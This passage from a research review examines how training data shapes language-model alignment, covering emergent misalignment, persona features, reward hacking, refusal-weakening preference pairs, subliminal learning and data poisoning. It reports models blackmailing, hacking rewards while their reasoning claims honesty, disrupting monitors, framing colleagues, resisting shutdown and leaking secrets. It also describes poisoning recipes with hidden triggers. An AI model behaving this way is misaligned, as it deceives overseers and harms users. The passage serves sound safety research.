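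Still, a model's choices can change greatly while its statements stay the same. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a charter of rules for assigning crews fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

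Replacing 164 of those examples with ones that favoured saving money reduced this to 13%. In conversation, however, the two models showed equal knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so only asking them about their values would not have revealed the difference.

Chen (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, reports results that similarly depended on the kind of test. An AI system flagged post-training examples that seemed likely to cause misalignment. Removing them usually improved models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether the removal helped in open-ended conversations.

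### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model the size of o4-mini. After pretraining, one version of the model trained on about 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

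On Tice and colleagues' questions, as expected, the version trained with aligned documents made the fewest misaligned choices, followed by the version without added documents and then the one with misaligned documents. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the held-out questions. All three versions made far fewer misaligned choices than Tice and colleagues' models.

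The order did not hold on seven tests in chat form. The version with aligned documents did better than the version with misaligned ones on a blackmail scenario, but worse on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. The two performed similarly on the other five. Both did at least as well as the version with no documents on every test, so the extra documents about misaligned AI did not make blackmail more likely in this model.

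The three versions did not differ significantly on average across the agentic tests, which covered secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents about misbehaviour, good or bad, may make the issue more prominent to a model and help it learn good behaviour later, but they say they have no good explanation.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued that post-training shapes an AI's values far more than pretraining text does. OpenAI's results fit this view, but they don't clearly refute the hypothesis that writing about dangerous AI makes models misbehave, because the two experiments differed in many ways.

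| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini, whose size is not public |
| Synthetic documents | 5.5 billion tokens, or about 500 million if added late | About 340 million tokens |
| When added | Throughout, in midtraining or just after it | After pretraining only |
| Mixed with other text | Yes | No |
| Post-training | SFT and preference training, with safety examples | SFT and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
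| Tests | Two-option questions | Two-option questions, chat and agentic tasks, with reasoning first |

The amount and timing of the documents probably matter less than they seem to. OpenAI's version resembles the models that Tice and colleagues added text to late in training, which showed the largest effects as base models. Scale and reinforcement learning are better candidate explanations. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but their reinforcement learning trained for harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's used maths and coding tasks that didn't push in the same direction as its documents.

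OpenAI's comparison also lacks a model trained on no stories about dangerous AI, which is the condition that matters most for the second claim. Its model had already trained on an unpublished corpus that almost certainly contained many such stories, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding more. If the first few thousand stories do all the damage, adding more would make little difference.

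### Timing and reinforcement learning

Later experiments have looked at some of these differences, mostly using text about good behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters when in training such text is introduced. The team inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents in 500 billion tokens of Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3. Another model wrote the comments to express the values in a constitution. One version of the team's 3-billion-parameter model trained on the comments from the start, and another trained on them only near the end. The comments and post-training were the same for both.

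On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, only early insertion led to safer choices. Its advantage over late insertion was about 4 percentage points for a smaller model with less training, and 19 points for the larger one. Late insertion was at least as good as early insertion at helping models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

OpenAI might therefore have seen a larger effect if it had added the documents earlier. But Tice and colleagues got their largest effects in base models by inserting documents late, so the evidence on timing is mixed. The kind of text may explain the disagreement, since Minder and colleagues' comments are written in the assistant's own voice, while Tice and colleagues' documents describe other AIs. The dilemmas were also two-option questions, so this experiment doesn't show how the models would act.

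Baines and colleagues got results closer to OpenAI's when they used reinforcement learning. They tested another model, Gemma-4-26B, on the same kind of ambiguous assignments. After supervised fine-tuning, reading about the charter raised by 34 percentage points the share of choices that followed it. After reinforcement learning without step-by-step reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. A version that reasoned before answering often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheaper crew.

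They also found that describing rules in general terms works less well than showing an AI applying them. GLM-4.5-Air was trained on documents about all seven rules of the charter, but its fine-tuning examples covered only five. It followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the charter documents. Much of this improvement disappeared when the researchers replaced the documents that showed an AI applying those two rules with general descriptions of them. Most conditions had a single training run, and the task is artificial. But if 190 million tokens about one set of rules can have so little effect after ordinary post-training, the robot stories scattered through a web corpus may not have much effect either.

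### Which claim has support

There is limited evidence that writing about dangerous AI can make models misbehave. Small models trained on such text late in training make more misaligned choices, even in new scenarios, and some of this effect lasts through post-training. But Tice and colleagues did not show that such text makes a finished assistant act worse in realistic tasks, and OpenAI looked for this effect and did not find it. There is stronger evidence that text about well-behaved AI helps, especially when the text resembles the test situations.

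The claim that such writing caused Claude's blackmail is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it. Testing it by retraining would require a model capable enough to attempt blackmail, and a $35,000 model would not be. Outsiders could run the experiment on Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model if it turned out to blackmail people, but the result would help explain Olmo 3's behavior, not Claude's.

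## Tracing emergent misalignment and lost refusals to training data

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to argue for enslaving humans. Researchers have since produced the same effect, called emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning models on subtly harmful medical, legal and financial advice. Models can also stop refusing dangerous requests even though nobody meant to give them bad examples. Researchers have tried to find the training text responsible for both effects.

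### Characters learned in pretraining

The leading explanation of emergent misalignment comes from OpenAI researchers who studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person would recognize, such as sarcasm or polite refusal. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OpenAI team found a "toxic persona" feature and could control emergent misalignment by turning it up or down. On this account, a model learns in pretraining to represent many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the kind of character who would give it.

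Anyone with a model's weights can check whether such features exist before fine-tuning and whether fine-tuning strengthens them. But the account also includes a claim about the pretraining corpus, that the model learned the features from text about villains and manipulators. Testing this claim requires a model pretrained without such text. Tice and colleagues found that their filtered model was still vulnerable to emergent misalignment, but they had filtered out text about AI, not text about human villains.

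### Turning persona features up and down

Vetter and colleagues looked for persona features in four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned copies of each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and other copies on good advice from the same field. The copies trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers to a set of open questions 17% to 35% of the time, while the copies trained on good advice almost never did.

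For each feature, the researchers subtracted its average activation in the good-advice copy from its average in the bad-advice copy, which cancels out changes that come from training on any medical text. Most of the features that increased most had no obvious connection to alignment, so the researchers picked about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, mockery or similar behavior. They then steered copies trained on good advice by adding a multiple of one feature's direction to the activations.

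Of the 126 selected features, 25 produced misaligned answers while keeping the model coherent. The strongest was a feature of Gemma 3 that responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil" or "uncensored". Turning it up made 62% of answers misaligned, far more than any of the fine-tuning did. The strongest feature reached 35% in Gemma 2, 25% in Llama and 16% in Qwen. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect.

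Steering could also reduce misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad advice had suppressed some features linked to caution, and turning one of these back up reduced Qwen's misalignment after medical fine-tuning from 21% to 2.5%. But turning down the features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it. So a feature that can cause misalignment is not necessarily the one that fine-tuning acted on.

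These results support the idea that the features exist before the harmful fine-tuning. They don't show that the features come from pretraining, because all four models had already been post-trained. Safety training often includes jailbreak attempts, as Olmo 3's does, so Gemma 3's strongest feature could have formed then. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a direction for "evil" early in Olmo 3's pretraining, which makes it plausible that at least some of the other features formed during pretraining.

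### Searching a proxy corpus

The developers of these four models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used a public corpus as a proxy. They took one million web pages from Olmo 3's pretraining data, spread evenly over 24 topics. For each of 23 features, they ranked the pages by how strongly each page activated it.

The top pages for some features were about villains, often from fan sites that describe fictional characters. Others were about domination and control, including first-person accounts of abuse. Features linked to sarcasm responded to pages with a mocking tone on many different subjects. Blogs and opinion pieces were common throughout. If these pages are typical of the data that shaped the features, a filter based only on harmful subjects would miss much of that data.

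The researchers then tested whether training on the pages causes misalignment. For three of the features, they selected 1,000 suitable pages, had a language model write a user request for each, and cleaned up the formatting without changing the content. Fine-tuning on these pairs mostly made the models incoherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, from a version of Gemma 3 that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

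GPT-4o-mini then wrote new request-response pairs based on the same pages. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on these pairs made 10.4% of its answers misaligned, with under 10% incoherent. Pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from randomly chosen pages made 4.0% of answers misaligned, so the content of the selected pages mattered. Pairs based on a Gemma 3 feature also caused misalignment in Gemma 2, and pairs based on a Gemma 2 feature did the same in Gemma 3.

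Vetter and colleagues can't say whether the model-written pairs worked because of their format or because of how language models write. Having people write the requests and responses would help separate these explanations. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. That would explain why a web page about a villain has little effect, since nothing in it presents the villain as the assistant. The failure of the human-written pages is not evidence against a pretraining origin, because fine-tuning a finished assistant on 1,000 pages is very different from training a new model on billions of them.

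Nobody outside the companies knows whether a particular page was in a model's corpus, but pages about villains are so common that every large web corpus must contain many. The more serious gap is that a feature's response to a page shows only that the model recognizes that kind of text, which it could have learned to do from other kinds. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that such pages helped to form the features. Adding or removing the pages during pretraining would test this directly, but the team could not afford to do so.

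The proxy also can't explain differences between the models. Steering worked much better on Gemma 3 than on Qwen, possibly because Google's data had more text of the relevant kind. Checking this would require both companies' corpora, since a single public corpus gives the same estimate for every model.

The researchers chose models for which other people had already released sparse autoencoders. If someone trained one for Olmo 3, the same search would cover text the model had trained on, and earlier checkpoints would show when each feature appeared.

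### Reward hacking in Olmo 3

Emergent misalignment can also follow reinforcement learning when a model learns to reward hack, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as the developer intended. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this in its own coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with public models and tools in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They chose Olmo 3 because every stage of its training is open, so they could start from the base model, as Anthropic had, without paying to pretrain one. They also used OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which have open weights but were released only in post-trained form.

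Golechha and colleagues ran two main versions of the experiment. In one, they described the available hacks in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to hack under most settings. In the other, they first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks, such as invented news articles and blog posts. They then gave the models a short round of instruction training, followed by reinforcement learning with no mention of hacks in the prompt. Both sizes of Olmo 3 learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

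Wider misalignment was much less consistent. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses for Olmo 3 after training on the documents and learning to hack.

| Model and run | General open questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, first run | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 65 |
| 7B, second run | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 39 |
| 32B, first run | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9 | 25 |
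| 32B, second run | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15 | 15 |

Most of the misbehaviour occurred in a single test, in which the model could blame a colleague. Golechha and colleagues trained control models in the same environments with the hacks disabled. The 32B model was clearly more misaligned than its control. The evidence for the 7B model is weaker, because its control had also become slightly more misaligned.

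Before any reinforcement learning, the synthetic documents raised the average misalignment score of Olmo 3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, though not of the two smaller models. Anthropic had found no such increase. The documents neither stressed nor played down a link between hacking and misalignment. If training on text about hacking can make a model somewhat misaligned, some of the misalignment in the finished models may not come from hacking. However, Golechha and colleagues trained on these documents without mixing in ordinary text, which may exaggerate the documents' effect.

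The reproduction refutes the general claim that learning to hack reliably makes a model broadly misaligned, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about its own models. Outsiders don't have Claude's weights, its post-training data or the environments in which it learned to hack, and any of these could explain the difference in results. Golechha and colleagues also dropped two of Anthropic's six tests and used a stricter judge on the rest, because the original judges had counted confused answers from small models as misaligned. One training setting seemed to matter too. When training included a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, the models often hacked while their written reasoning described an honest attempt, and they showed less misalignment.

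Golechha and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the training corpus may lead open models to associate reward hacking with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does. Learning to hack would then do less to change the character they play. They propose adding documents about AI safety to midtraining to see whether misalignment increases. Researchers could first search Olmo 3's existing training data for text that condemns reward hacking, though they can't compare the result with Claude's data.

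### Preference pairs that weaken refusals

Preference data is much easier to examine, because there is less of it and each pair marks one response as better than the other. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, used it to predict, before training began, what a model would learn. Their data was the 260,000 preference pairs in Dolci Instruct DPO, Ai2's dataset for Olmo 3 Instruct.

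They ran both responses in every pair through a sparse autoencoder and grouped together features that tend to be active at the same time, such as those involved in refusing. They also sorted the pairs into 512 groups by what the responses were about, without regard to which one Ai2 had marked as better. For each group of pairs and each group of features, they calculated:

effect = average of (preferred − rejected) inside the group − average of (preferred − rejected) in all other pairs

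Here "preferred" and "rejected" stand for how many of the features are clearly active in each response. Subtracting the second average removes differences found throughout the data, such as preferred responses being longer. A strongly negative effect for refusal in a group of dangerous requests predicts that training will make the model refuse such requests less often. The researchers kept only effects with the same sign in both halves of the data.

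To check the predictions, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's SFT data, then trained it on the preference pairs and measured which features had become more or less active in its responses. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). A version that predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt was less accurate, with an R² of 0.58. The test prompts came from the preference data, so these figures don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar requests.

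One prediction was that the data would weaken refusals, and it did. Preference training made Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Llama 3.1 8B more likely to comply with harmful requests, as it did Llama 3.1 70B with the Tülu 3 data. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change may be a general drop in refusals rather than something specific to harmful requests.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives an example of the pairs responsible. The user sets up a fictional world without ethics and asks the model, playing a rogue AI, to find a drug dealer. The preferred response plays along, and the rejected one refuses. This preference may be a side effect of how Ettinger and colleagues paired a large model's responses with a small one's. If only the small model refused, its refusal counted as the worse response, whatever the user had asked for.

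To test whether such pairs are responsible, researchers have to retrain the model without them. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* reports this test on OLMo 2 7B, which had also started to comply with certain harmful requests after preference training. Removing the pairs that their method flagged reduced the behaviour by 63% without harming general performance. This is good evidence that the flagged pairs caused most of the change, though about a third remains unexplained. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the same pairs reduced the behaviour by 78%, but this is weaker evidence of what the original pairs did, because the swap trains the model to refuse.

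Bhalla and colleagues tried several other remedies on the newer models. The most reliable was to change the reward:

new reward = old reward + λ × (how strongly the response expresses refusal)

A larger λ favors refusal more strongly. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, this increased refusals of harmful requests and kept most of the gains in general ability. It is a better remedy than removing data because it can make a model refuse more than the data alone would. But that means it could work even if the preference pairs were harmless, so it is a worse test of where the problem came from.

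Refusals may be an unusually easy behaviour to trace. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that in Olmo 3 7B, many of the behaviours that normally appear in supervised fine-tuning also appeared after training only on code or only on reasoning problems, but refusal was the main exception. The researchers' best guess is that the other behaviours come with the general shift into acting as an assistant, not from a small set of examples.

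### A change nobody had thought to test

The search also found a group of prompts asking for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The preferred responses are detailed versions of the scene, and the rejected ones are polite refusals. After preference training, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. Ai2 (2026) describes this as a change in Olmo, but Bhalla and colleagues measured it in the Llama model they had trained on Olmo's data.

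The example is silly, but it would be almost impossible to find by testing a finished model, because nobody would think to ask about it. A more serious case involved sycophancy. The model's overall scores barely changed, but it began to praise users who sent it nonsensical theories about physics, which a standard sycophancy test would have missed.

Even after the researchers removed the fan fiction pairs, the model still became somewhat more willing to write the stories. They found a much larger set of similar examples in the SFT data, and they suspect that SFT had already established the habit and that other preference pairs then strengthened it. Someone with only the preference data might have concluded that the fan fiction pairs were irrelevant. Of the four narrow behaviours the researchers tried to suppress, only one, inventing links to resources on sensitive topics, fell by a statistically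 significant amount.

Ai2 quotes Ekdeep Singh Lubana, one of the researchers, as saying that access to the individual responses made it possible to trace these changes to their source. The researchers did not need an open pretraining corpus, however. The method worked on Llama 3.1, whose pretraining corpus is unpublished, because they had the data for the stages they were studying.

### Forecasting misalignment from a dataset

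Chen addresses a similar problem without examining the model's internals. Chen's benchmark contains more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given kind of misbehaviour, such as deception. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. The answers come from fine-tuning the models and giving them multiple-choice tests before and after.

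Leading AI models did poorly when simply shown part of the data and asked for a forecast. Their AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. Chen's system reached 0.80 by combining four pieces of information:

- how often this kind of misbehaviour had appeared in other fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the dataset encourages it, as judged by an AI that searches the data
- how strongly the dataset encourages misbehaviour of any kind
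- how often the model chose the bad answer before fine-tuning

The test used models and datasets that the system had not trained on. The models were the five most capable, so the system had to forecast the behaviour of stronger models from weaker ones. Each dataset had only 1,000 examples, and many were written to cause misbehaviour, so the result may not carry over to ordinary post-training.

A correct forecast doesn't show which examples are responsible. Chen saw an improvement on multiple-choice tests after removing flagged examples, but it may come partly from having less data, since the comparison with removing the same number at random gave mixed results. The evidence that the flagged examples caused the misbehaviour is therefore weak.

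### How directly each design tests an origin claim

The proxy search, the UK reproduction and Goodfire's ablation differ in what the researchers changed between one training run and another.

| Design | What the researchers changed | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Search a proxy corpus for text that activates a feature | Nothing in the original training | The model recognizes this kind of text |
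| Train on added documents, then reward hacking | The documents, and whether hacking is possible | Such documents or rewards can cause misalignment in the models tested |
| Remove flagged preference pairs and retrain | The suspected data | Those pairs caused part of the change in that model |

Only the ablation directly tests where a particular model's behaviour came from. Chen's forecasts are more like the proxy search because they rely on reading the data. However, the fine-tuning runs used to score them are small insertion experiments.

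Ablation is practical for preference data because preference training is short and comes late, so researchers can rerun it from the SFT checkpoint. Ablation is harder for persona features. If they form as early as Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results suggest, removing villains from the midtraining data would be too late, and researchers would have to pretrain a new model.

Training a model of the size Tice and colleagues used would cost about $35,000. One model could be trained without the pages that most strongly activate the persona features, and another without the same number of random pages. Both would then be fine-tuned on the same bad medical advice. If the first model became clearly less misaligned than the second, that would be the first direct evidence that such text causes the misalignment. If both became equally misaligned, that would count against this explanation, though its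 supporters could reasonably reply that a model can also learn about cruelty from history books and the news.

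## What a published corpus still cannot show

In most experiments so far, researchers began by choosing suspicious text, such as stories about dangerous AI or preference pairs that reward compliance. This works only if the text that causes a behaviour looks like a plausible cause. Even when every document is available, reading them may not reveal the cause, for several reasons.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

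In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through text that seems to have nothing to do with that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely followed in their own experiments:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
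2. Discard any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without mentioning cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

A student model trained on lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher often says cats when asked for its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues saw this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues produced it for several more, using 10,000 lists for each animal. The original Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. When the researchers trained and tested students of a wolf-loving teacher with Qwen's default system prompt, the rate rose to as much as 50.4%, and with a ChatGPT system prompt it reached 97.9%. Someone could read all 10,000 lists without finding anything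 about wolves.

A likely explanation is that the teacher's preference for wolves slightly changes which numbers it generates. Training the student on those numbers adjusts its weights to imitate the teacher, and because the two started with the same weights, the same adjustments also make the student favour wolves. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect requires teacher and student to start from the same model.

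The wolf effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which trains only a small set of extra weights. A setting called the rank determines the size of that set. With Qwen's default prompt, the effect peaked at rank 32 and was almost gone at rank 512. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. When they removed the system prompt that one student had trained with, it mentioned wolves 12.9% of the time, down from 50.4%.

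Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. That is probably too strong. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) transmitted a trait to Google's Gemma 3 at every LoRA rank they tried. They also did so by training all the weights, although the effect later faded in most of those runs. Still, the original effect is unlikely to matter much for Olmo 3, because its teachers came from Alibaba and DeepSeek and didn't share its starting weights.

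### Removing the harmful actions

A result from July 2026 is more worrying because the teacher and student were different models. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 fictional records, generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, of an AI agent using tools. In these records the agent completes an ordinary task but does something harmful along the way, such as shutting down another agent's program. Dixit then had Gemini remove the harmful actions and trained a second model on what was left. Dixit also trained other models on records that were harmless from the start.

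The table shows how often each model leaked confidential information in one of Anthropic's fictional scenarios.

| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with those actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless records written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
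| ToolACE, a public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful actions made no difference. Dixit concludes that the harmful intent is spread throughout each record, in the choice of words or the order of the steps.

There may be a simpler explanation. Gemini was told to delete any step in which the agent checked its own permissions or the available resources, but to leave the system prompt unchanged. The system prompt lists the agent's tools, which could include tools for making these checks. The filtered records may therefore show an agent that could check its permissions but never does, and a careful reader might notice this. Dixit looked for suspicious tool names and found none, but that search wouldn't reveal a missing step. The experiment also used one student model and one version of each test prompt.

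Whichever explanation is right, training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. But Dixit discovered this by training a model on the data and testing it, which anyone can do with a published dataset. Hidden influence therefore limits what people can learn from reading a corpus more than what they can learn from retraining on it.

### When clean data strengthens bad data

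Clarke and colleagues found that the effect of a document can depend on what else is in the training data. They studied poisoned data, which is data prepared to give a model a hidden behaviour. In their main example, a teacher model told to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists written by the ordinary model for other users. A student trained on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

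The researchers suggest that this happens because every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so the examples don't show which of the two goes with the teacher's habit. The student tends to link the habit to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, so when they are included, only the name predicts it. The researchers saw the same pattern in other settings, including a smaller effect on misaligned behaviour.

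Counts of suspect documents are hard to interpret. Two students were each trained on 5,000 poisoned lists, but only one had the hidden behaviour. Percentages are even more misleading here, because the poisoned share of the training data fell from 100% to under 5% as the effect grew.

Ablations also cannot always divide an effect among the documents that caused it. Deleting the poisoned lists would take the rate of German answers from 72% to 0%, and so would deleting the clean ones, so each set would appear to account for the whole effect. An ablation measures what some documents contributed given the rest of the corpus, and these contributions need not add up to the total.

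How often this happens in ordinary training is unclear. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models on purpose-built data and did not test pretraining. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data closely. When general instructions and responses replaced the clean lists, the German answers disappeared. However, with 50,000 or more poisoned lists, Gemma 3 needed no clean data. A large number of suspect documents is therefore still a reason for concern, even though finding only a few doesn't guarantee safety.

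If anything, the finding supports publishing whole corpora, because an auditor who received only the 5,000 suspect lists would have trained a model on them, seen nothing unusual and approved them.

### Published text by models with unpublished data

Much of the published post-training data comes from models whose own training data is secret. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 generated most of the responses in Olmo 3's SFT data, and two Qwen models generated one of SmolLM3's two preference datasets. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that Ai2 spent about 4.9 million GPU-hours generating and filtering synthetic data for Olmo 3. The final training runs took 1.5 million, though on different chips, so the hours aren't directly comparable. Even Olmo 3 Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, was first fine-tuned on long reasoning responses because this improved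 its maths and code.

If Olmo 3 learned to flatter users from responses that QwQ wrote, outsiders can't find out where QwQ learned it. Using Olmo 3 as the teacher for a future model wouldn't solve the problem, since Olmo 3 learned partly by imitating QwQ and R1.

Many questions, though, can be answered without tracing the data any further back. To test whether those responses made Olmo 3 flatter people, researchers can have a different model write new responses to the same prompts, retrain and compare. Dixit did something similar by having both Gemini and Claude write harmless records for the same tasks. The model trained on Gemini's records leaked information somewhat more often, so it seems to matter which model writes the records, and Dixit could measure this without either company's corpus. The claims that still can't be tested are about origins, such as whether flattery first came from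 human feedback.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Nobody can run a separate ablation for each of billions of documents. Influence functions are a shortcut from statistics that estimates the result from the finished model. They combine two directions: the way training on the document pushes the model's weights, and the way the weights would have to move to change the behaviour. In the form that Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, give:

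change in f if document i is removed ≈ (1/N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here f measures the behaviour and N is the number of documents. The gradient q is how f changes as each weight changes, and gᵢ is the same for the model's loss on document i. H is the curvature of the average loss over the training data, which describes how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

Suppose, for example, that the "model" is one number, fitted to ten data points by least squares, so that it equals their average of 5. One of the points is 14. If f is the model itself, then q is 1. With a loss of half the squared error, H is 1 and g is 5 − 14 = −9. The formula predicts that removing the point will change the model by −9/10 = −0.9. The other nine points average 4, so the true change is −1.

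The estimate is close because this loss has a single lowest point, which retraining will always find. Neural networks are different. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the estimates matched retraining well for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but poorly for neural networks. Most of the mismatch had three causes:

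- A network retrained from scratch can end up with quite different weights from one that continues from the finished model.
- Researchers add a term to H to make the calculation possible, and this keeps the estimate close to the existing weights.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum.

According to Bae and colleagues, influence functions give a good estimate of how the finished model would change if we made it fit a document less well but kept its other predictions much the same. That can help in finding mislabelled data. But an origin claim is about a model that never trained on the document, and the estimate may not hold for that model.

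*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One test case was an AI assistant that refuses to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential passage found was science fiction in which a lonely ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. This fits the idea that models learn to resist shutdown from stories about AI, but the second passage was about a man dying of thirst in a desert, so the common theme may be survival. The search covered only part of the pretraining data and none of the assistant's fine-tuning.

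### Checking the estimates by retraining

Two studies from late 2026 tested influence functions on models small enough to retrain. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or both halves of a particular fact, such as Paris and France. They checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores were of the removed kind.

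The best method scored up to 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for words like "himself", which a keyword search found every time. For facts the best result was 35%. In the models trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one half of the fact. (Earlier tests on OLMo 2 also gave mixed results.)

Some of these apparent misses may be real influences. Removing the sentences about a fact lowered the models' accuracy from about 20% by less than 4 percentage points, so the models must have learned many of the facts from other text or from sentences the filter did not catch.

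Dai and colleagues tested this possibility for grammar. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they identified the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained without them. Accuracy on the pattern fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. It fell more for every pattern, in models with five different sets of starting weights. For the five patterns common enough to compare, removing the influential sentences also reduced accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern.

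This is the best evidence that influence functions can identify text that matters to what a model learns. It also suggests that searching a corpus by topic can miss such text, because the sentences that did most to teach a pattern were often not examples of it. If the same is true of flattery or blackmail, the documents responsible may not mention either. However, the models had only 67 million parameters, and the scores don't predict the size of the effect of removing a document. Dai and colleagues needed 270 retrained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours to check their scores.

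Influence functions work especially poorly for combinations of training items. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that the standard method estimates a group's effect by adding up its members' effects, so it can't represent a case like Clarke and colleagues' number lists. Attribution is also difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own responses. Removing one item can then change all the data that comes after it, as *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out.

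A newer method, Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025), avoids much of the approximation by calculating how a small change in the weight given to each training example would have carried through the entire training run. It predicts the effect of removing data almost perfectly, but only for one run with its random choices held fixed. The calculation takes about as much computation as training the model, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). It also has to follow the original run, so outsiders could attempt it only on a fully open model.

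### The cost of retraining

Every estimate eventually has to be checked by retraining, so the cost of retraining limits which claims people can test. The table uses GPU-hours from Morrison and colleagues for most of the Olmo 3 stages and from *LinMix* (2026) for the two small models. The midtraining figure is an estimate based on Ettinger and colleagues, who ran two copies in parallel on 512 chips each for about a day and a half. Prices assume $2 per GPU-hour.

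| What to rerun | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining through the first SFT stage | 1,121,000 | $2.2 million |
| Olmo 3 7B, the same stages | 247,000 | $490,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, preference training and reinforcement learning | 97,000 | $190,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B, midtraining | About 18,000 | $37,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct, its own post-training | 7,100 | $14,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, its own post-training | 4,200 | $8,300 |
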